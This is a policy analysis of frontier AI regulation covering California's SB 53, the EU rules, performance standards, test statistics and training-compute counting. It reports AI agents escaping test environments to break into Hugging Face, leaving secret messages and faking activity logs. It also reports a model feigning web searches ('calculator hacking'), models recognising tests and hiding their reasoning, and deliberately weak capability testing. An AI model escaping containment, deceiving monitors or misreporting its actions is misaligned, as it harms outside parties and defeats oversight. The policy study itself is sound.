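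None of the state duties sets a safety outcome. The figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion look like a performance standard, but they only tell developers which risks to write about. Suppose a developer concluded that its new model had a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster on that scale. SB 53 would let it release the model, provided that its framework didn't forbid this and it published an honest summary. (Other laws, such as those on negligence, would still apply.)

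New York came closest to an outcome rule. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amending act, as published by the New York State Senate, replaced that text with an article that is based on California's law and omits the ban.

The complaint is largely right about safety but wrong about reporting. Developers must report incidents by legal deadlines, include risk results in their model reports and avoid misleading statements, whatever their own frameworks say. But those frameworks determine what they must do to make a model safe. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee acknowledged this in its analysis of SB 53, noting that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic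 risks.

This arrangement can punish the more careful developer. Suppose one company promises in its framework to withhold any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until outside experts have tested the safeguards, while a rival promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards". Both then release equally dangerous models without outside tests. The first company has broken SB 53 and could owe $1 million, while the rival has probably complied. Massachusetts avoided this problem in its toxic chemicals law by letting firms ignore their plans, though that is not much better. Enforcing a plan makes its promises binding, but also gives the company's lawyers a reason to remove the specific ones.

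A company can also loosen its framework before doing something the old version prohibited. It must publish and explain the change within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the explanation. Until the company publishes the change, the public could be reading a framework it no longer follows.

Developers can choose to include performance standards in their frameworks. If a company promised not to release any model that scored above a certain level on a named hacking test, the state could enforce that limit under SB 53. The EU goes further by requiring developers to mitigate systemic risks whatever their frameworks contain. Under the Code, though, each developer proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the Commission would have to show that those criteria were too weak.

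### The first year of compliance

All three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Some of these changes came before SB 53. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI gave itself the option to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. A company with a clause like that in its framework can lower its standards and still comply with the framework. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has also warned that many of them are quietly retreating from commitments.

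Almost no information about incident reporting is public. California has not published a count of the reports it has received, and its first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. She also said that no frontier company's models had reached the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. If she is right about the thresholds, the legislature should have expected no reports at first, and an absence of reports would look the same whether developers had nothing to report or had failed to report.

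Outsiders can check the public documents more easily. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its Astra models. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and the group said the company had not done so. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI may have failed to publish a complete transparency report, failed to follow its own framework, or both.

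A watchdog group can make that kind of check online by comparing the list of promised assessments with the list of published ones. The check detects only missing documents. If OpenAI had published a loss-of-control assessment with badly designed tests or wrong results, the Midas Project would have had little to compare it with. Volkswagen customers had a similar problem, because the laboratory certificate didn't show what their cars emitted on the road.

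### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious test of SB 53 so far came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible, according to Arnold and Llerena.

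Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it in July, and OpenAI took days to connect the attack with its own test. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had detected irregular activity as early as May.

OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Most of the definition didn't apply, since nobody was known to have died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

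It is less clear whether the deception clause covers the episode. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which closely resembles deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. SB 53 exempts tests designed to elicit that behaviour, but OpenAI designed this one to elicit hacking. The dispute would then depend on whether the episode showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", which lawyers could argue either way. In practice the developer decides first, because it chooses whether to file a report.

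A shorter deadline would not have helped, since OpenAI announced the event well within 15 days. New York and Illinois require reports within 72 hours, but their laws closely follow California's, so an event that falls outside California's definition will probably fall outside theirs too. The EU Code's five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the facts much better because it doesn't require anyone to get hurt. However, one of the two models involved was unreleased, and the AI Act mainly governs models that developers have put on the European market.

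Anthropic and Meta have disclosed escapes similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of these events triggered SB 53. Companies have often disclosed such escapes weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

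In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This would fill a gap in the law, which requires developers to report incidents they discover but sets no standard for how closely they must look for them. A company that monitors its test environments less closely will therefore have fewer incidents to report.

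### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His office called it "entirely foreseeable" because, it said, OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. Its spokesman said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

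Both of Bonta's claims rest on general laws older than SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how safely it develops and tests models, and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. He also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. SB 53 also bans misleading safety statements, but Bonta could have sued over the testing itself under SB 53 only if OpenAI had departed from its framework.

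The suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it names, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 episodes as one violation by each entity, the fines would total $400,000, less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. A court could count violations differently, though. Bonta also wants the court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which would matter far more than the fines to a company of OpenAI's size. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

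The figure of 80 is probably the most informative number to come out of the affair, and the state learned it from an investigation. Further information has come slowly. In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has been open, and cites its technical report and the independent one it commissioned. SB 53 gives the state no way to settle this dispute, because the Office of Emergency Services cannot inspect a developer's records under the law.

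### Whether mandated transparency is enough

Supporters of these laws mostly defend them as a beginning. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Ziosi and colleagues similarly argue that a state should begin with a law that produces evidence, because acting too early may lock in rules that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" and want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They aren't disinterested, because one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped write the California policy report behind the law and has since joined Anthropic.

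Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that no current law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. In its view, disclosing a weak plan more fully doesn't make the plan any stronger. Developers' record of rewriting their frameworks supports the objection, but the objection doesn't settle what "adequate" would mean for a model whose abilities nobody fully understands.

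The case for starting with transparency depends on the law producing evidence, and in its first year SB 53 produced little that anyone outside the state government can see. Public knowledge of the July events came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's own announcements, investigators whom OpenAI chose to let in, and the attorney general. Widening the definition of an incident to cover escapes that hurt nobody would be an easy improvement, and OpenAI's proposal suggests that at least one large developer could accept something like it. It would not answer the objection about adequacy, because a developer could report every escape briefly, accurately and on time, and still run the next test in the same environment.

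## Whether AI safety can be written as a measurable outcome

None of the three US state laws says how safe a frontier model has to be. A performance standard would, for example by setting a maximum rate of harmful answers. The argument for writing one has four premises:

- The regulator can specify the harm in advance.
- Someone can measure the harm, or a good proxy for it, before serious damage occurs.
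- The result depends mainly on the developer.
- The measure still tracks the harm once developers are trying to score well on it.

A limit on car exhaust meets all four conditions if the test resembles real driving. For frontier AI, the answer depends on which result the regulator picks. A harmful-answer limit would cap how often a model gives dangerous help when asked. A capability ban would stop a developer from deploying a model that scores above a threshold on a dangerous capability, such as helping novices make biological weapons, unless the developer has safeguards proven to work. A catastrophe limit would cap the probability that a developer's models cause a disaster in a given year.

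China already has a kind of limit on harmful answers. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a technical standard that requires developers to compile at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it shouldn't. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The 5 percent limit prevents a model from passing by refusing every question.

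### Government sets the result, others choose the method

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic argue that legislatures lack the technical skill to turn a goal into detailed requirements as fast as AI changes. Industry standards bodies have more of that skill, but they are unelected and end up settling political questions such as what counts as discrimination.

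Hadfield and Clark propose that the government set the outcome, either as a number (how often a bank's software approves fraudulent transactions) or as a principle (a reasonably low rate of accidents). It would then license private regulators, and every company in the field would have to hire one. A private regulator for self-driving cars might collect data directly from the vehicles and use machine learning to spot driving that makes a crash more likely. Companies could switch regulators, so the regulators would compete to be cheaper and more efficient. The government would revoke the licence of any regulator that didn't achieve the required outcome. It might then supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and private investors would have a reason to fund better ways of regulating AI.

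Their example for frontier models concerns biological weapons. Developers would have to hire a licensed red-teaming company, whose staff try to make a model misbehave. A government expert group would license companies whose work justifies "high confidence" that a model doesn't make it easier for terrorists to produce certain toxins. The group would define "high confidence" and might add numbers later. This seems a sensible way to choose testers, but it differs greatly from using an accident rate. The government can count crashes and withdraw a licence, but here it would judge the red-teamers' methods because it hopes no attacks will ever happen.

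Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition between private regulators is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a particular type of AI, which is close to the situation at the frontier. They also worry about weak supervision, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

In *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, the International Center for Law & Economics favours performance standards because many existing rules assume that a human is in control. One US standard requires a foot control for a car's brakes, which makes little sense in a car without a driver. The Center would require the vehicle to show that it can stay in its lane, avoid obstacles and respond to traffic signals. In January 2018 General Motors asked for an exemption for a self-driving car. The regulator took 15 months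 just to ask for public comments, and the company withdrew its request in 2020.

Where nobody yet knows enough to write a good standard, the Center would rely on existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while agencies gather evidence. Its model is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight. That law delayed rules on spacecraft design until companies had made enough flights to show what was needed, unless a serious incident occurred first, and it required companies to tell passengers about the risks. The Center says regulators now have enough flight data to write performance standards.

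But the same law let regulators keep licensing launches and enforcing safety standards to protect the general public. Unlike the passengers, victims of an AI-assisted attack would not have agreed to the risk. So the spaceflight example supports waiting in some areas of AI, but also early rules against catastrophic risks to bystanders. The International Center for Law & Economics doesn't say what result a general-purpose model should achieve. It would leave performance standards to federal agencies that know particular sectors, and would have Congress block state laws on how developers design and train models.

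### Specifying the harm

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife. A restaurant might use such a model to take orders, and a regulator could test how often it gets them right. If the restaurant then lets the same model answer questions about allergies, a mistake could kill someone, and the standard for taking orders wouldn't cover it. A performance standard is incomplete unless the regulator can list every problem in advance, and people keep finding new uses for these models.

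Coglianese and Crum accept that performance standards could work for narrow tasks, such as checking legal citations. Their *Leashes, not guardrails* also gives the example of an AI-assisted braking system, which could take the same test as any other brakes. For general-purpose models, they prefer management-based regulation with regular audits, because firms are better placed than regulators to learn how people use their products.

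This argument is strong against a single safety score for each model, but weaker against a standard for one particular catastrophe. A limit on car exhaust is useful even though it does nothing to prevent crashes. SB 53 already lists a few kinds of catastrophic harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the related argument that limits on risk are especially justified where a single event would cause large-scale harm and there is no downstream company to hold responsible instead.

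Coglianese and Crum could answer that specifying a disaster doesn't specify how a model might contribute to it. A model might explain a method, fix software or help plan a purchase. Testers will only check the routes they think of, so the dispute becomes one about measurement.

The regulator also has to set a number for acceptable risk. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Coglianese asks how safe is safe enough. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want a public authority to set the highest acceptable failure rate, and the conditions in which it applies, before any testing begins. The developer would then have to show statistically that its system complies. They compare this to setting a speed limit, which means accepting some accidents in exchange for mobility. Developers may not volunteer a number. One framework reviewed in *Evaluating AI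 Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored zero for quantifying its risk tolerance, and the reviewers found no evidence that its developer had consulted the public or regulators about that tolerance.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose a model fails a share p of all tests, and each test is independent of the others. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer that has seen no failures can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5 percent likely:

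(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A developer that runs 3,000 tests without a failure has therefore shown that the failure rate is at most about 0.1 percent.

| Highest failure rate to be shown | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |
| One in a billion | About 3 billion |

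A single failure raises the requirement. To show a rate of at most 0.1 percent with one failure, the developer needs about 4,700 tests.

The number of dangerous requests a model receives determines whether 0.1 percent is low enough. A model that receives a million a day could give 1,000 harmful answers daily at that rate, but only one at a rate of one in a million. Software can run and grade millions of prompts, so either limit is practical to test. The Chinese minimum of 500 questions is too few to verify either limit. A model that refused all 500 would have shown only that its failure rate is at most 0.6 percent, and the standard lets a model answer 25 of them.

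A limit on the risk of catastrophe is far harder to test this way. The only direct evidence is a year without a catastrophe, and one such year is consistent with an annual risk of up to 95 percent. Showing that the annual risk is below 1 percent would take about 300 such years, with the models unchanged throughout.

Aviation is the usual example of safety written as a measurable outcome. According to Levy and Perl, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. But manufacturers also follow a standard that requires them to trace flight software through every stage of development. Much of the assurance that aircraft meet the failure limit therefore comes from rules about how engineers work.

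Levy and Perl suggest that a developer could certify a neural network for emergency braking to the same one-in-a-billion level. Their method makes small random changes to each image and fits a bell curve to the network's scores to estimate the rate of failures too rare to observe. It then adds a margin of error for having tested only a sample of images. With their formula, reducing that margin to one in a billion with 99 percent confidence would take about two billion billion images. They also say that the bell curve often fits language models' scores badly when the changes are typing errors. A harmful-answer limit is largely about deliberate attacks, which they say the method doesn't cover.

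In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each query is to produce a dangerous response, then track how the highest of these probabilities grows as they try more queries. They used this pattern to forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Such forecasts could warn a developer early of rare failures, but they don't prove an upper limit on the risk, because the pattern might not continue.

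### Whether tests resemble real use

The 3 ÷ n calculation works only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Suppose a developer writes 30 questions and rewords each in 100 ways. If the rewording makes no difference to the model, the developer has in effect run only 30 tests, and a clean result shows only that the failure rate is at most about 10 percent. Rewording can also make a large difference. Levy and Perl cite research by Stanovsky and colleagues in which minor changes of syntax made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. Attackers search for wording that works and can then share it, so their prompts aren't a random sample. Models can also behave differently in tests than in real use.

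OpenAI has compared its pre-release test results with how a model behaved after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had a new model write a replacement. Another model graded the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. After the release, the researchers graded real conversations with the new model in the same way. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

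OpenAI's usual tests use prompts that caused trouble for earlier models. When a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, these tests predicted the direction of the change correctly 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The simulated conversations predicted it correctly 92 percent of the time on comparable behaviours. A regulator who relied on a harmful-answer limit based on the usual tests would have learned little about whether a new model was safer in use than the old one.

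The simulation was less accurate about exact rates, which a performance standard needs. Most of its forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. If the law had set a limit of 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed before release based on the forecast, but its real rate would have been more than three times the limit.

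Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated system and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real system, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than a forecast that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. It was more accurate than this forecast mainly where behaviour had changed a lot, which are the cases a regulator most needs to know about.

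Ordinary tests are also easy for a model to recognise. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 correctly identified at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from traditional evaluations and mistook about 5 percent of real conversations for tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simple check of whether tests are realistic, which a regulator could require. The developer measured how often its model said it was being tested during safety evaluations, and compared this with how often it said so during deployment. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. This check would miss a model that noticed a test without saying so.

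The forecasts in Williams and colleagues' main study cover ordinary chat but not business customers or OpenAI's coding tool, where models increasingly act on their own. In a separate experiment, the researchers simulated well enough the files and software that coding agents use that another model could hardly distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. This encouraging result shows that the sessions were realistic, not that forecasts based on them would be accurate. Rare disasters are even harder to forecast, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

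Ordinary conversations are of little use for testing compliance with a capability ban, which depends on what a model can do for someone who tries hard. Testers have to be as persistent as a real attacker, and a low score may only mean that they gave up too early. "Proven safeguards" are also difficult to define. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting past it.

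### Whether the developer caused the result

A model's answers and abilities come mostly from its developer, so a limit on harmful answers and a ban on certain capabilities largely satisfy this premise. Responsibility for any resulting harm is harder to assign. Coglianese and Crum point out that it might lie with the developer, the source of the training data, a company that built a product on the model, or the user. Someone could also ask three companies' models for one step each of a dangerous plan without getting any answer that a grader would call harmful.

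Another problem with a catastrophe limit is that risks add up across developers. If ten developers each stay within a yearly limit of one in 10,000, the public faces a total yearly risk of up to about one in 1,000. The regulator would have to divide an acceptable total among companies whose number keeps changing. The risk also depends partly on things developers don't control, such as how well hospitals and power companies defend their computers against attack.

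### What developers do once the measure counts

Volkswagen's cars could pass the official emissions test because the company knew how the test was run. A developer could similarly train its model on a fixed list of 500 questions, and under the Chinese standard the developer writes the list itself. A regulator could reduce this problem by keeping its own questions secret and changing them often.

Simulated deployment is harder to exploit because its questions come from real users, so training a model to do well on them would mostly improve its behaviour in use. But a developer could still benefit from weaknesses in the grading. Williams and colleagues note that graders often detect deception by reading a model's written reasoning, and that future models may learn to write reasoning that hides their intentions.

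A capability ban gives developers a reason to want low scores on tests of dangerous skills. The easiest way to get a low score is to test badly, so a developer could pass by putting less effort into the tests.

Limits on catastrophic risk depend on estimates, which are easier to bias than test results. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how such a limit might work. Developers would map the steps that lead from a hazard to a disaster and estimate the probability of each step. Independent experts would audit the risk model, and a regulator would compare the estimated risk with a limit set in advance.

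Suppose a disaster requires four steps, and the probability estimate for each could be wrong by a factor of three. If all the errors ran the same way, an estimated risk of one in 10,000 could be as high as one in 120 or as low as one in 810,000. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the lack of reliable estimates as the main limitation of risk thresholds, and warns that thresholds may encourage developers to produce artificially low estimates. If a developer underestimated each of the four steps by 22 to 29 percent, the size of the bias in German banks' default estimates, the final estimate would be roughly two-thirds too low, and an auditor might not find any single step unreasonable. A regulator could require the pessimistic end of the range to meet the limit, which would at least reward developers for reducing the uncertainty.

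### Before and after release

A limit on harmful answers and a capability ban mostly apply once a developer releases a model, but a model can cause harm earlier, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. During training and testing, a regulator has no customer conversations to sample.

A performance standard for this stage could be based on events inside the company. For example, it could require that no agent gain access to a computer outside its test environment. This requirement is specific, meeting it is clearly the developer's responsibility, and most violations would be discovered without a catastrophe. OpenAI's record of more than 80 losses of control suggests that there would be events to count. Because the developer would count them itself, the standard would also need a prescriptive rule on monitoring, similar to the one OpenAI has asked California to adopt.

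After release, observers can compare how often a model misbehaves with the developer's forecast. Williams and colleagues suggest publishing both the forecast and the observed rate. A law could require this before it set any limit, and the results from a few releases would show how large a margin of error the limit should allow. Bank supervisors similarly compare banks' forecasts of trading losses with the actual losses.

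Outsiders could make their own, rougher forecasts. Williams and colleagues repeated their method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with about 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. This kind of monitoring suits frequent, minor harms but is little help with a harm that has to be prevented the first time.

### Starting with principles

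*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce the risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level, and making most of them more specific as regulators learn more. Such a principle is a performance standard that doesn't define the acceptable level numerically. Coglianese and Crum argue that rules like this work much like liability, because a firm can't measure in advance whether it complies.

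Schuett and colleagues would address the vagueness with close supervision. Regulators would have investigative powers and might permanently station staff in developers' offices. Before deploying a new model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. Independent experts would test models for dangerous capabilities and check whether companies followed their own policies.

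The proposal rests on seven stated assumptions, including that developers are best placed to invent new safety methods and that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. The assumption about regulators is plausible, but judging a safety case takes expertise that regulators mostly lack, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and admit that this could favour either principles or rules. A company can interpret a vague principle in its own favour or follow a precise rule to the letter while ignoring its purpose.

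They accept that more detailed rules, such as a list of forbidden capabilities or a limit on training compute, might be better if some of these assumptions are wrong. US nuclear regulation developed in roughly the opposite order to their proposal, starting with concrete rules and later becoming more principle-based.

California has adopted the flexible part of this approach without most of the supervision, since no agency can reject an inadequate framework. A regulator with that power could already use a capability threshold to trigger closer review, even though no one can yet define proven safeguards. A model that scored above the threshold would need an approved safety case before release. Developers would still have a reason to run weak tests, so someone else would have to run or at least repeat them.

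## How training compute is counted, reported and checked

Frontier AI laws use training compute to define which models they cover, because a developer can estimate it while still planning the training, before there is a model for a regulator to test. Compute also roughly tracks ability. When developers use more compute to train larger models on more data, the models' errors in predicting the next piece of text fall along fairly regular curves, known as scaling laws.

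Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, list two more advantages of using compute. Compute is expensive, so a threshold mostly covers companies that can afford to comply, and outsiders can in principle check the figure without learning how the model works. They also warn that compute is a poor predictor of how well a model will do any single task.

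Training compute is an input, like the fuel a power plant burns. Fuel determines a plant's carbon dioxide emissions almost exactly, but compute does not determine a model's safety in this way. Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in how often they deceive users or help with a weapon. A compute threshold is therefore a way to decide which developers to regulate, rather than a measure of safety. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes it as a regulatory trigger for picking out models that may deserve closer scrutiny. A developer that reports a falsely low figure can avoid all the other duties at once.

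### Thresholds and notification

The EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations, is a tenth of the 10^26 in the three US state laws. The EU figure was unchanged in July 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, though the Commission must amend it when technology makes it out of date.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold or learning that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission (2025) says developers should estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, since they have to reserve the chips in advance anyway. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold still has to track the total throughout the model's life.

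Erben and colleagues think developers typically know one to three weeks before the main run that they will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues want each notice to state the run's length, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the model's basic design, so that the Commission can redo the calculation.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer can also argue in the notice that the label shouldn't apply because its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and the full duties apply unless the Commission agrees. The burden of proof is therefore on the developer, which also holds the evidence.

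The US federal government briefly imposed its own reporting duties. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) says that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set reporting triggers at 10^26 operations for a model and at a peak capacity above 10^20 operations per second for a data centre. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), companies had to report their plans for frontier training runs, their security measures, their safety test results, and any large data centres or large foreign cloud jobs. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The data-centre trigger was probably easier to enforce, because a building full of chips is visible even if no one reports a training run.

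### What counts towards the total

The AI Act counts "cumulative" compute, meaning all the computation intended to improve a model's abilities before release. The Commission's guidelines list the kinds of computation this includes, and the Commission may revise the list as methods change.

| Developers should count | Developers need not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and the developer's later fine-tuning | Safety evaluations and red-teaming |
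| Writing private synthetic data, including any the developer discards | Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights go into the new one | Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new one imitates |
| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Recalculating intermediate results to save memory |

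Leaving out safety evaluations is sensible, because otherwise a developer could stay under the threshold by testing less. The treatment of synthetic data (training text written by another model) is odder. Suppose a developer uses a model with 500 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts) to write 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 10^25 operations to the developer's count, as much as the entire EU threshold, even if the developer keeps only the best tenth of the text. But if the text is publicly accessible, the developer doesn't have to count any of these operations.

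Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data, partly because an auditor can't easily tell from a dataset which model generated it. They concede that the AI Act's preamble includes this compute in the total.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, though the Commission says it will base enforcement on them. California's SB 53 is much less specific. It counts compute from the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer, but provides no formula or margin of error.

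### Two counts of one run

Consider an invented model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens. For each token, the software performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The architecture-based method multiplies these together:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

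That is nine times the EU threshold and 10 percent below the American one.

The hardware-based method starts from the data centre:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Suppose the developer used 50,000 chips for 4.5 million seconds, or 52 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, close to the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. At full speed, the chips would have performed 2.25 × 10^26 operations. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation at 20 to 60 percent.

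| Utilisation | Training compute | Above the US threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 × 10^25 | No |
| 35% | 7.9 × 10^25 | No |
| 40% | 9.0 × 10^25 | No |
| 45% | 1.01 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 60% | 1.35 × 10^26 | Yes |

The two methods agree if utilisation was 40 percent. But two competent engineers could honestly estimate 35 and 45 percent for the same run, for example if one counted only the operations the model needed and the other counted everything the chips did, including recalculating results that the software had discarded to save memory. The Commission lets developers leave out the recalculation, while California's SB 53 doesn't address it. The choice of method could therefore decide whether this developer has any duties under SB 53.

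Other choices can shift the count much further. Chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an auditor who assumed the wrong format would be off by a factor of two. Many models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If the example model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training would have taken 9 × 10^24 operations, just below even the EU threshold. An outsider who knew only the total number of parameters would overestimate its compute tenfold.

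Training runs often crash and resume from a saved copy. It isn't obvious whether the repeated work counts, but it may make little difference to the total. When Meta trained Llama 3, chips failed about every three hours, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this reduced utilisation by only about 1 percent.

The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent, and expects the developer to document its assumptions. This margin is realistic, especially for an estimate made before training, but it is wide enough to leave unclear whether some models exceed the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could have actually used 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the margin.

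Later training can also push a model over the threshold. The example model, at 9 × 10^25 operations, needs only another 10^25 to reach the US threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports estimates that training after the main run makes up 10 to 20 percent of a model's total compute. If the 9 × 10^25 covers only the main run, the total would be exactly 10^26 with a 10 percent share for later training and 1.13 × 10^26 with a 20 percent share. A developer that calculated compute at the start and never updated the figure would therefore undercount the total.

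The rule is different when another company does the later training. Under the EU guidelines, that company takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original compute, which would be 3 × 10^25 operations here. The one-third rule spares thousands of small firms that adapt existing models, but it also lets a company use nearly three times the EU threshold to improve someone else's model without becoming its provider.

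### Checking the count from outside

The easiest check is to compare the hardware count with the architecture count, and Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both. A large gap would suggest a mistake or a false figure. But engineers often calculate utilisation from the number of tokens processed per second, using the same six operations per parameter. If a developer does that, the hardware count is the architecture count in another form, and the two will match even if the number of tokens is false. The check therefore works only if at least one of the figures comes from an independent measurement.

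Several kinds of evidence could supply it.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Usable in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | Cloud company, or the developer if it owns the data centre | Technically yes, but the EU's legal right to them is unclear |
| Energy records | Electricity supplier and data-centre operator | As a rough check |
| Chip sales and inventories | Chipmakers, resellers and data-centre owners | For finding large clusters |
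| Training logs | Developer | In the EU, on request |
| Re-running samples of the training | Developer, which has the data and saved copies | Only if the developer cooperates |
| Reports from the chips themselves | Data-centre owner or an auditor | No, still a proposal |

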